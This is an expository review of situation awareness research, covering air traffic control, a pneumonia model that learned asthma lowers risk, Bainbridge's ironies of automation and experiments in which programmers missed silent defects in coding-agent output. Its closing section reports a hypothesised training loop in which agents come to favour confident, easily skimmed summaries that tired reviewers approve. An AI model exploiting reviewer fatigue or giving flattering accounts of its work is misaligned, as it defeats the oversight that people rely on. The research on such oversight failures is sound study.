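# Situation awareness in human-AI teams and the cost of context missing from the model's data

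## What situation awareness is, and what a model's data leave out

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The phrase comes from military aviation, where fighter crews used it to name the quality that won air combat. From the late 1980s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, applied it to anyone who runs a fast-changing process in which mistakes have serious consequences, such as pilots, air traffic controllers, anaesthetists and power station staff.

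Many of these people now work alongside an AI system that takes in data about the same situation and returns a forecast, a risk score or a recommendation. A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system working on the same task, each depending on the other's output. Such teams often rely on the person to supply facts the system lacks. For example, a triage nurse may have seen the patient wince, or a dispatcher may have just heard on the phone that a road is closed. Missing context is the set of facts that are relevant to the outcome but absent from the model's input data. Researchers also call these facts unobservables, private information or unique human knowledge. To supply them, a person has to follow the situation and know what data the model uses, and it is possible to do one without the other.

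### Three levels

The engineer Mica Endsley published the standard definition of situation awareness in 1988, and the US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still uses it. The definition has three levels. Level 1 is perception of the relevant elements of a situation, Level 2 is comprehension of what they mean for the person's goals, and Level 3 is projection of what they will do in the near future.

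Air traffic control illustrates the levels. En route controllers manage aircraft cruising between airports, each within a block of airspace called a sector. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, report that the American rule at the time required two aircraft below 29,000 feet to stay at least 5 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Above that height, the vertical minimum was 2,000 feet. Suppose the radar shows two aircraft at 33,000 feet. Perception is reading their positions, speeds and headings, and hearing one of the pilots acknowledge a turn. Comprehension is recognizing from this information that the aircraft are at the same height on crossing tracks, and that the rule forbids them to come close. Projection is working out that they will pass 3 miles apart in about two minutes. The controller then tells one crew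 to descend, which changes the traffic, and perception starts again. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) also uses the example of a controller to describe this loop, and treats accurate projection as the mark of an expert.

People can fail at any level of situation awareness, but they fail mostly at the lowest, perception. Endsley's 1995 study of major airline accidents linked to pilot error found an awareness problem in 88% of them, and 72% of those problems were failures of perception. The figure was 69% in a later count of 33 incidents involving air traffic controllers, summarised by Endsley and Rodgers, although the reports were voluntary and so the sample is not representative. In about half of the controllers' perception failures, the data were available but the controller did not monitor them, usually because of a distraction. In 18.2%, the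 data the controller needed were not available. The same is always true of a model with missing context, because the missing facts never reach it.

### Freezing the simulation

Asking people how aware they feel is of limited use, because someone who has missed an aircraft does not know they missed it. Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to address this. While the operator works in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks every screen and asks questions at all three levels. The questions include where each aircraft is, how high it is and which pairs are about to come too close. The experimenter then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation at that moment.

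Endsley and Rodgers used a modified version. Twenty working controllers at the Atlanta center watched replays of real errors, in which a controller had let aircraft come closer than the rule allowed. Each replay covered the ten minutes up to the error and stopped twice, two minutes before the error and when it happened. The controllers then got a map of the sector with no aircraft on it. They marked every aircraft they could remember and gave its call sign, altitude, speed and heading. They also answered questions about meaning and the future: which aircraft would leave the sector within two minutes, which had not yet carried out their instructions, and which pairs had lost separation or would lose it on their present courses.

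The controllers reported 67.1% of the aircraft present. For those they did report, they got the altitude right 59.7% of the time, the heading 48.4% and the speed 28.0%. They picked out only 23.2% of the aircraft that had not finished carrying out an instruction, but 86.2% of the pairs with a separation problem. In heavier traffic they did worse on nearly every question, but not on the one about separation. Endsley and Rodgers interpret this as controllers giving up detail under load to keep track of what matters most. That is plausible, though the scoring slightly overstates how well the controllers did, because it ignored pairs they wrongly named as problems.

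These controllers were watching traffic that someone else had controlled. Endsley and Rodgers thought a controller's job might be similar under heavy automation, where awareness tends to suffer because people only monitor.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, found more evidence of validity for probing techniques, especially SAGAT, than for the alternatives. It also found complaints about the usability of probing techniques. SAGAT has a precondition that matters for human-AI teams. Someone must list in advance what the operator ought to know, and the simulator must contain the right answers. A question about an aircraft's altitude easily meets that condition. A question about whether the conflict-warning program has the instruction the operator just gave by radio would meet it too, but only if an experimenter thinks to ask it.

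### What a person in a human-AI team has to know

Endsley defines team situation awareness as every member having the awareness that their own responsibilities require. Shared situation awareness is narrower. It requires members to have the same picture only of the items that more than one of them needs. The National Academies conclude that it does not help for someone on the team to have a piece of information if the member who needs it does not.

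When a team includes an AI system, the model may be the member without the information. *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), also by Endsley, divides what the members must know into taskwork, agent and teamwork awareness. Suppose the controller now works with a program that predicts conflicts from radar data. Taskwork awareness covers the traffic. Agent awareness covers whether the program is running normally, how reliable it is in weather like today's, and what it is likely to flag next. Teamwork awareness covers how the work is currently divided. If the program may send instructions to aircraft directly, the controller has to know which aircraft it has already dealt with. The National Academies' committee adds self-awareness, since controllers who notice that they are tired or overloaded can hand work over.

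In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to AI agents that can plan and act over many steps, and stress that roles may shift during the work. A person therefore needs to keep track of an agent's strengths, limits and role as they change, whereas a fixed description from a training course might once have been enough.

The National Academies committee includes the information an AI system has among the things people must be aware of. For missing context, this item matters more than the others. Suppose the controller has just told a pilot by radio to descend, and the program flags a conflict involving that aircraft. If the controller wrongly assumes that the program has accounted for the descent, the warning will seem to show that the descent won't be enough. If the program has accounted for it but the controller thinks it hasn't, the controller will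 dismiss a correct warning. In both cases, the controller may understand the traffic perfectly but is wrong about the program's inputs.

The committee expects such mismatches to be common because people and AI systems use different sensors and sources and will probably interpret their information differently. It recommends better displays and communication, and more research on both.

### The dispute over the concept

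Some people in human factors doubt that situation awareness explains anything. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that the field relies on concepts taken from everyday talk that only look scientific. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of people to relax when a machine is in charge. They argued that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking the phenomenon into measurable parts, can't be proved false by any observation, and are soon applied to situations they were never meant for. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, repeats the warning for practitioners and gives "loss of situational awareness" as an example of a phrase that starts turning up everywhere once an investigator adopts it.

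The most damaging criticism is that explanations based on situation awareness are circular. *The danger of losing situation awareness*, a 2015 essay by Dekker, takes this criticism from the psychologist John Flach. An investigator infers from a pilot's wrong action that the pilot lost awareness, then uses the loss of awareness to explain the action. This labels the error without explaining it and places the fault in the pilot's mind. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed studying what people do instead of inferring uncertain states of mind.

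In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation against criticism. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from performance. A concept that yields predictions can be refuted if those predictions fail.

The reply to the circularity objection seems right, at least where someone has measured awareness. A SAGAT score comes from comparing the operator's answers with the state of the traffic, and the experimenter can calculate it without knowing whether the operator went on to make a mistake. An error can also occur without a significant change in the measure. In the Atlanta study, controllers' recall at the moment of the error was not significantly different from their recall two minutes before it. Flach's objection still applies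 to accident reports that infer lost awareness from the accident itself, because they have no separate measurement of awareness.

Researchers have long argued over the statistics on how well situation awareness scores predict performance. Endsley published a meta-analysis in 2021 that covered 243 studies of situation awareness measures. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, cite its main result to counter two colleagues who had described the discipline as fading. Objective measures predicted performance in 89% of the studies that used them, with a mean correlation of 0.46. Far fewer than 243 studies tested prediction; the appendix on prediction listed 46 papers.

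Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) had already re-examined those papers in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*. They found that Endsley had counted a paper as fully predictive if at least one of its correlations was positive and statistically significant, however many others were not. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of that size has about a 41% chance of finding any given one significant, so the chance that at least one of the three is significant is 1 − 0.59³, or about 79%. Counting this way nearly guarantees a high share of "predictive" papers. Endsley's average of 0.46 had a similar problem, because it included only the significant and nearly significant results. Bakdash and colleagues could use 38 of the papers, and this filter had removed 124 of their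 241 correlations. When all 241 were included, the mean fell to 0.29.

In a broader search, Bakdash (2021) and five co-authors coded 678 effects from 77 papers and found a slightly lower mean correlation of 0.26, with individual effects plausibly ranging from −0.15 to 0.60. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in performance associated with awareness, which is about 7% at 0.26 and 21% at 0.46. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association.

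Endsley and Sasangohar object that Bakdash's team ignored the logical links between particular aspects of awareness and particular aspects of performance. They have a point, since we shouldn't expect a controller's knowledge of the weather to predict whether they get call signs right, and including such mismatched pairs lowers the average correlation. But researchers have to decide which pairs belong together before seeing the correlations, and Endsley used the results to make the selection. The best current estimate is that people who know more about a situation do somewhat better in it, though how much better varies greatly with the task. Improved awareness is therefore weak evidence of better decisions, and researchers who want to show better decisions should measure them.

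Neville Stanton and colleagues raised a different objection in 2006. They argued that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and tools, whereas Endsley's model places it in individual people. Gao, Xu and colleagues explain this view and largely agree with it in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023). On this view, the radar screen, the controller and the pilots each hold part of the information. Their parts need to be compatible but don't need to be identical, because each has a different job. The right information needs to pass between them at the right time, in a form the receiver can use. Gao and colleagues complain that most research on human-AI teams still considers only one side's awareness, usually the human's.

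Both approaches are useful for studying missing context, because they cover different parts of the problem. If the controller knows about the descent and the program does not, the controller will do well on a test of awareness, but the team can still make mistakes. Stanton's approach draws attention to the link that was never built between the radio and the program. Whether the controller knows that the link is missing is a question about one person's beliefs, so Endsley's kind of measurement is needed to answer it.

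### Missing context and what it is worth

A formal definition helps to separate facts that matter from facts that are merely absent. Let Y be the outcome that people care about, X the data that the model receives, and Z a further fact that also affects Y but is not in X. Someone has to choose an action *a*. The loss L(*a*, Y) is a number for how bad it is to have taken that action when the outcome turns out to be Y. The value of Z is the expected loss of the best decision given X alone, minus the expected loss of the best decision given both X and Z:

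$$V(Z) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,Y)\mid X]\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,Y)\mid X,Z]\Big]$$

Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. When the action can change the outcome, as a medical treatment can, each expectation must be for the outcome that would follow if someone took that action.

In an invented example, the program's radar data give a pair of aircraft a 20% chance of coming too close. Turning one away always prevents this and costs 1 unit in fuel and delay, while letting them come too close costs 100. On the radar data alone, doing nothing has an expected cost of 20, so the best decision is to turn an aircraft every time, at a cost of 1. Z is whether a pilot has acknowledged an instruction to descend. The pilot has done so in 80% of these cases, and there is no danger; in the other 20%, the aircraft will certainly come too close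 unless one is turned. Someone who knows Z turns an aircraft only in the dangerous cases, at an average cost of 0.2, so knowing Z is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 units per case.

A fact missing from the data can be relevant to the outcome and still have no practical value. Suppose instead that the pilot's acknowledgement, Z, only moves the risk to 10% or 30%. Z still predicts the outcome, but turning an aircraft is the best choice at either figure, so the decision is the same with or without Z, and V(Z) is zero.

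For an ideal decision-maker, V(Z) is never negative, because someone who knows Z can ignore it. Real people may give a fact too much weight, or adjust for it when the model already includes it, and then do worse than if they had never known it. V(Z) is therefore best read as an upper limit on what a well-informed person could add.

Facts can be missing from a model's data for several reasons, and the remedies differ. Some facts were never recorded, such as the hesitation in a pilot's voice that made the controller suspect a misunderstanding, and only someone who was there can supply them. Other facts were recorded, but designers withheld them from the model because of cost, privacy or law, or by oversight. For example, the radio instructions may be on tape while the program reads only radar. An engineer could add this missing data. A record can also be out of date, like a flight plan filed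 before the crew changed its route. This is in one way worse than having no record, because the model has an entry for the route and nothing about it looks wrong. Finally, a fact may lie outside the sensors' range, as when an aircraft flies too low for the radar to detect.

A gap is hardest to notice when designers leave a fact out of the model's training data. Endsley and Rodgers report that American en route centers recorded 430 separation errors in 1993 while handling about 37 million aircraft. A program trained to estimate collision risk from the tracks of all those flights, without the controllers' instructions, would learn that aircraft on converging paths almost always miss each other. That is true because controllers turn them. Better live data would not help the program, because the error is in what it learned.

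### The pneumonia model

Something very similar happened in medicine in the 1990s, when an American research project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to treat in hospital and which at home. Gregory Cooper and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods. They built each model from the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested it on 4,352 more. The models did well by ordinary standards. Fewer than 1.5% of patients died among the roughly 30% that the models rated most likely to survive.

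Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) revisited the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The most accurate method had been a neural network, which scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical formula. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. Another method produced rules that a person could read, including one that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

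The rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia accurately described the records, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. X was each patient's history and the findings on arrival, Y was whether the patient died, and Z was the treatment in between.

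In a hypothetical example, 5% of asthmatic pneumonia patients die with intensive care and 20% die without it, while 10% of other pneumonia patients die wherever they are treated. Every asthmatic patient in the records had intensive care. A model trained on those records, with no data on treatment, predicts a 5% risk for asthmatics and 10% for everyone else, so it ranks the asthmatics safest. A hospital with 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of them asthmatic, has to send 100 people home. If it follows the ranking, it sends home the asthmatics, and 20 of them die, along with 90 of the other 900 patients, for a total of 110 deaths. A doctor who knows about the intensive care keeps the asthmatics in intensive care and sends home 100 of the others. Then 5 asthmatics and 90 others die, for a total of 95, so not knowing about the treatment leads to 15 more deaths.

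Strictly, those 15 deaths are more than the value of Z as defined above, which compares the best decision with Z to the best decision without it. Sending the asthmatics home was not the best decision on any correct reading of X. It looked best to someone who mistook the 5% risk in intensive care for the risk at home. When Z is missing from the training data, the user lacks a fact and has a misleading number in its place.

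Testing the model on more patients would not have exposed the mistake. The test patients came from the same hospital records, so the asthmatics among them had also had intensive care, and the prediction that they would survive was correct. The mistake was found because a doctor could read the rule and thought it absurd. The project's researchers decided that the neural network was too risky to use on patients, despite its accuracy. It had presumably learned the same thing about asthma, and it might have learned other such patterns that nobody could find by inspecting it. The 2015 paper describes a model that keeps most of the accuracy and adds up a separate contribution from each input and from some pairs of inputs. A doctor can look at the contribution from asthma on a graph, see that it wrongly lowers the predicted risk, and correct it.

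Nan van Geloven and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, point out that "the patient's risk" can mean several things when treatment may follow the prediction, including the risk under the care similar patients usually get and the risk with no treatment. For the invented asthmatics, the first is 5% and the second is 20%. Both are correct, but someone deciding whether to withhold treatment needs the 20%. Van Geloven and colleagues ask developers to say which risk a model predicts, and they show with data on kidney patients that the choice changes the estimates.

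A model can harm patients and still look accurate, as Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). The asthma mistake would have become apparent once the hospital used the model, because patients it rated safe would have started to die. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If a model predicts poor outcomes for a group of patients because doctors treated them badly in the past, doctors who trust it may withhold an effective treatment. The patients then die, and the prediction comes true. The model may still distinguish patients who die from those who live as well as it did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model's predicted risks match the observed death rates both before and after its introduction, it has not been useful for treatment decisions, because better treatment would have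 changed those rates. Hospitals therefore can't tell whether a model is helping or harming patients by watching only for a drop in accuracy.

### Three questions

Three questions help explain why the pneumonia project ended without harm to patients. The same questions apply to a radiologist, a judge or a person remotely helping a driverless taxi.

1. Who held the missing fact?
2. Did that person know that the model lacked it?
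3. Could the fact still change the decision?

The doctors on the pneumonia project knew that asthmatics were routinely sent to intensive care. They found out that the model lacked this fact only because one of the several methods happened to print its rules. The fact could change the decision because the models were still under study and the researchers were free to reject one. If the project had tried only the neural network, the doctors would still have known about the treatment, but would have had no reason to suspect that the risk scores left it out.

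## People who watch automation work: from navigation aids to coding agents

The doctors on the pneumonia project knew about intensive care because they treated the patients. People learn facts like this by doing a job. If a machine takes over and they only watch, they may stop learning them, and would then have little to add when the machine's data are incomplete. Researchers describe an operator as "out of the loop" when the operator has stopped following a process because a machine runs it, and is slow to detect or correct its failures.

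Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. Endsley also links out-of-the-loop operators to major accidents in power grids and oil drilling.

### How watching erodes awareness

Suppose an operator in a chemical plant used to hold a reactor at a steady temperature by hand, and now watches an automatic controller do it. Before, the operator had to read the temperature, work out why it was rising, open a cooling valve and see whether that helped. Every adjustment tested the operator's understanding of the reactor. An operator who only watches sees the same numbers but doesn't have to explain or predict them, so that understanding can fade even while the operator is looking at the screen.

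Attention also lapses. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites vigilance experiments, published in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. A classic countermeasure is to make operators log the readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

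Each uneventful week also makes checking seem less worthwhile, which is partly sensible. If the controller fails once in 5,000 hours, an operator who checks it every hour will find nothing wrong 4,999 times for each fault. The operator could have spent most of that time on other work, but can't tell in advance which check will find the fault.

Automation also gives operators worse feedback. Suppose the cooling system develops a slow leak. An operator working by hand would notice having to open the valve a little further each hour. An automatic controller makes the same adjustments unseen, and the temperature stays on target until the valve can't open any further. Bainbridge called this camouflage. Displays can also leave people mistaken about what they have told the automation to do. Endsley cites an Airbus A320 that crashed on approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have meant to select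 a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but instead selected a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, which is several times as fast.

After a year of watching, the operator is also out of practice because they haven't adjusted the valve by hand for months. When the controller fails, they have to step in without having expected trouble or knowing how the reactor got into its present state.

### Bainbridge's ironies

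Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out most of this in a five-page paper. Engineers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the system and take over when conditions become abnormal. A process that needs a manual takeover has probably already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and less other work than usual. But automation has removed the daily practice that would have maintained that skill.

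Bainbridge described how operators lose skill when they stop practicing. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too far and makes the process swing around the target. A former expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may control it like a novice, and can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy control.

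Taking over also requires knowing the plant's current state, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge reported that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, since the operator can't redo the calculations fast enough and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Checking is more feasible when the computer lacks context that the operator has. The air traffic controller who heard a pilot acknowledge a descent only needs to know that the conflict-warning program lacks that fact, and doesn't have to redo the program's calculations.

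Bainbridge suggested giving operators a period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical, and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. Bainbridge also knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual on night shifts unless managers were present. A later rereading, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), goes further, arguing that variability in how people work is an asset that most human factors remedies depend on.

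### The navigation experiment

Bainbridge's argument rested largely on experience in industry and studies of manual control. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested a central part of it in an experiment where participants chose routes for a car with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying stored rules. The experiment compared five arrangements, from least to most automated: the person decided alone; the system recommended a route and the person chose; the system selected a route and waited for the person's consent; the system selected a route and went ahead unless the person vetoed it; and the system decided everything. The expert system then failed, and participants had to make the next decisions by themselves.

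People who had worked with more automation understood the situation less well, and those with low awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Participants had taken in the facts about the routes but were less able to say what those facts meant for the choice. The loss was in comprehension, the second of the three levels of awareness, and not in perception. Participants who had kept more control lost less awareness.

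Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the loss of situation awareness. Participants still perceived the facts, which supports this conclusion, because people who had stopped looking would have missed them. A person can therefore read everything on the screen and still be out of the loop. Pilots and controllers in accident and incident reports mostly failed at perception, but they had longer shifts and more distractions than volunteers in a short experiment.

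### Eighteen experiments together

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it had more authority or took over a later stage of the work. In a hospital, for example, a program might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or give the drug through a pump.

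Onnasch's team tested the hypothesis that more automation improves results while it works and makes them worse when it fails. This is nicknamed the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team used rankings. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and the results from worst to best, and treated conditions as tied if the difference between their results was not statistically significant. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings means that results improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means that they got worse with every step.

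| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is well supported, but the evidence of harm is weaker. Awareness fell in five experiments, showed no effect in four and rose in two. Onnasch's team used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction, and neither of the two negative averages would be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-tailed test. But treating every non-significant difference as a tie may have hidden small, real effects.

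The team's most practical finding concerned the step from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that spanned this step, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. A plausible reason is that people who still have to choose keep working out what the information means, as in the navigation experiment. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the figure is fragile.

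*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) used a dynamic control task to follow up the idea that an intermediate degree of automation would keep people involved. It was one of the two experiments in which awareness rose with automation. Onnasch's team found no safe middle level across the experiments, and each increase in automation seemed to add some risk when the automation failed.

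### The control-room dispute

Most participants in these experiments were students, and the tasks were simple. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews followed procedures for testing a pressure relief system, using one manual and three increasingly automated versions of a computerized aid, and a valve failed to close during the work. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and on handling the failure did not appear.

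In a reply the same year, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections:

- The valve failed while the automated aid kept working, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve.
- The awareness measure asked operators how important various readings were. Someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
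- The operators' own ratings of feeling out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference in how well people handle a failure.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether gains there came at the price of worse performance in failures.

The objection about awareness is persuasive because a rating of importance, unlike SAGAT, does not test whether operators know the plant's present state. The small number of crews also makes the lack of an effect on failure handling hard to interpret. These criticisms weaken the evidence against the lumberjack effect in expert work, but they don't supply evidence for it, and the 2014 analysis had very little of that either. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open. Research on partly automated cars is divided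 too. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies find the automation leaves drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others find a workload similar to ordinary driving.

Jamieson and Skraaning argued in 2018 that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so researchers can't predict how people will perform in a real control room from experiments on simple tasks. Their 2024 paper, *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, uses three aviation incidents to argue that automation failure has been defined too narrowly. They are right to want a broader definition for missing context, because a model that lacks a fact still works as designed and gives an answer that would have been reasonable without that fact. An experiment in which the automation suddenly shuts down shows how people cope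 with a failure they can see, but it provides little evidence about whether they would notice a wrong answer that looks normal.

### Endsley's ironies of AI

Endsley's 2023 paper applies Bainbridge's argument to systems that learn from data. It starts from what Endsley calls the automation conundrum: the more functions automation covers and the more reliable it is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know what is happening and be able to take over. Endsley then adds five ironies.

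AI is still not very intelligent, so people have to cover for it in new situations. People also understand a system less well the more adaptive it is, because it has no readable rules and may change after they have learned how it behaves. Greater capability also weakens people's usual ways of compensating. Someone who feels they have lost track of a situation normally slows down and looks for more information, but people are poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they were. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent.

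The fourth irony is the closest to the problem of missing context. Organizations expect users to make up for an AI system's deficiencies with their own knowledge, but those deficiencies are hard to see, often even for the system's developers. Users also tend to start from the system's recommendation and look for evidence that agrees with it, so they don't form an independent view that could expose a gap. Fluent language also removes cues that people use to judge information, such as its source, its date and conflicts between reports.

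Of Endsley's ironies, the claim that AI is not very intelligent has dated most. Endsley based it partly on ChatGPT's first months, and AI agents now carry out long software tasks with little help. The other ironies get worse as AI improves. They remain largely predictions drawn from older automation, but they can now be tested with coding agents.

### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a goal in ordinary language, edits a program's files, runs the code and reports when the task is done. The programmer's job shifts from writing code to reviewing it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular AI users. Some knew they were barely checking the AI's work and had decided the task didn't deserve more. Others realized they were barely checking only when something went visibly wrong. One became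 careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

The main experiment had 36 participants, most with intermediate Python skills. Each completed two rounds of three short tasks, and an agent wrote a single function for each task. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task. For another, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed a set of automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. For the third, it visibly failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

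Participants readily recognized the visible failures, which is unsurprising because they could not move on until the checks passed. They found and fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate was about 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. It also depended heavily on the defect. In one task, the agent's gym billing code ignored refunds, and nine of 12 participants fixed it. In another, the code was supposed to merge overlapping classes held in the same room, but it also merged back-to-back classes, so classes from 9 to 10 and 10 to 11 became one class from 9 to 11. Only one of 12 participants fixed that.

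Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Most participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking as more thorough on the one they caught. Participants apparently had some idea of how thoroughly they had checked, but little idea of whether they had checked in the right place.

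Participants who resolved a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8. The successful participants also spent more of that time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish success from failure, and eye movements were an unreliable indicator. Counting keystrokes would therefore tell a company very little about the quality of its oversight.

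### Why running tests was not enough

Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got, which shows where the reviews failed for the 43 unresolved defects.

| Where the review stopped | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Compulsory checks only | 6 |
| General checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
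| A test of a specific requirement, but one unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect on the screen, which the participant did not recognize | 5 |
| Defect recognized but not fixed | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 cases, then, the participant never tested any specific way in which the code might break a requirement. A test is informative only if correct and defective code would give different results on it. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

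$$\frac{P(\text{defect}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{no defect}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{defect})}{P(\text{no defect})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{defect})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{no defect})}$$

In this experiment, two of every three pieces of code began with a defect. Correct code always passed the compulsory checks, and so did half of the defective code. On average, then, one correct piece and one defective piece out of every three passed on the first attempt. Code that passed on the first attempt therefore had a 50% chance of being wrong, though participants had no way of knowing this figure.

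Rerunning the supplied example for the billing task, however many times, would leave the odds at 1 to 1, because both the correct and the defective code would pass and the last fraction would be 1. A member with a $40 charge and a $40 refund would make a much better test. Correct code would give a balance of zero and the defective code would give $40, so one run would show whether the code handled refunds.

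To think of the refund test, a reviewer has to ask how the code might break this requirement. One participant noticed that the supplied example for a different task never mixed capital and small letters, although the requirements said that case should not matter. The participant tried mixed-case input and the code failed. Other participants asked the agent to write the tests and ran whatever it produced. This can work if the reviewer understands what the tests cover and leave out.

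Participants did better in the second round, fixing 51% of silent defects compared with 28% in the first. They checked about as often, but their checks were better aimed and they more often understood the results. Between the rounds they had seen how their first three solutions had done, and one said this made them suspect a trap. That feedback may explain part of the gain, and so may practice. In ordinary work, a programmer who hands over a silent defect may not hear about it for months.

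A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive, because the second figure comes from only six people and the order of tasks also affected which defects participants saw. It fits the older account, in which a success makes the next check seem less necessary.

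The experiment's 39% figure covers only six defects that the researchers planted in short functions, so it is not a general estimate of how often programmers catch agents' mistakes. Some participants also said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. In actual projects the stakes are higher, but reviewers also have far more code to read.

Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Samuel Kaufman and colleagues, whose title calls programmers "poor and overconfident judges" of AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what should be true when a program runs. Also in 2026, Shipi Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers who oversee agents often took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

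### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use findings like these in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* to argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. An agent produces plans, explanations, commands and results faster than anyone can review them, and it asks for approval so often that users start to approve without reading. Users also lose the knowledge needed to judge the work because they no longer do it themselves, and people who learn a trade with agents may never acquire that knowledge.

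Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate agents. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers treat that approval as a sign of good work, training will favour such summaries, making careful review even less likely. The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and do not measure it in a deployed agent.

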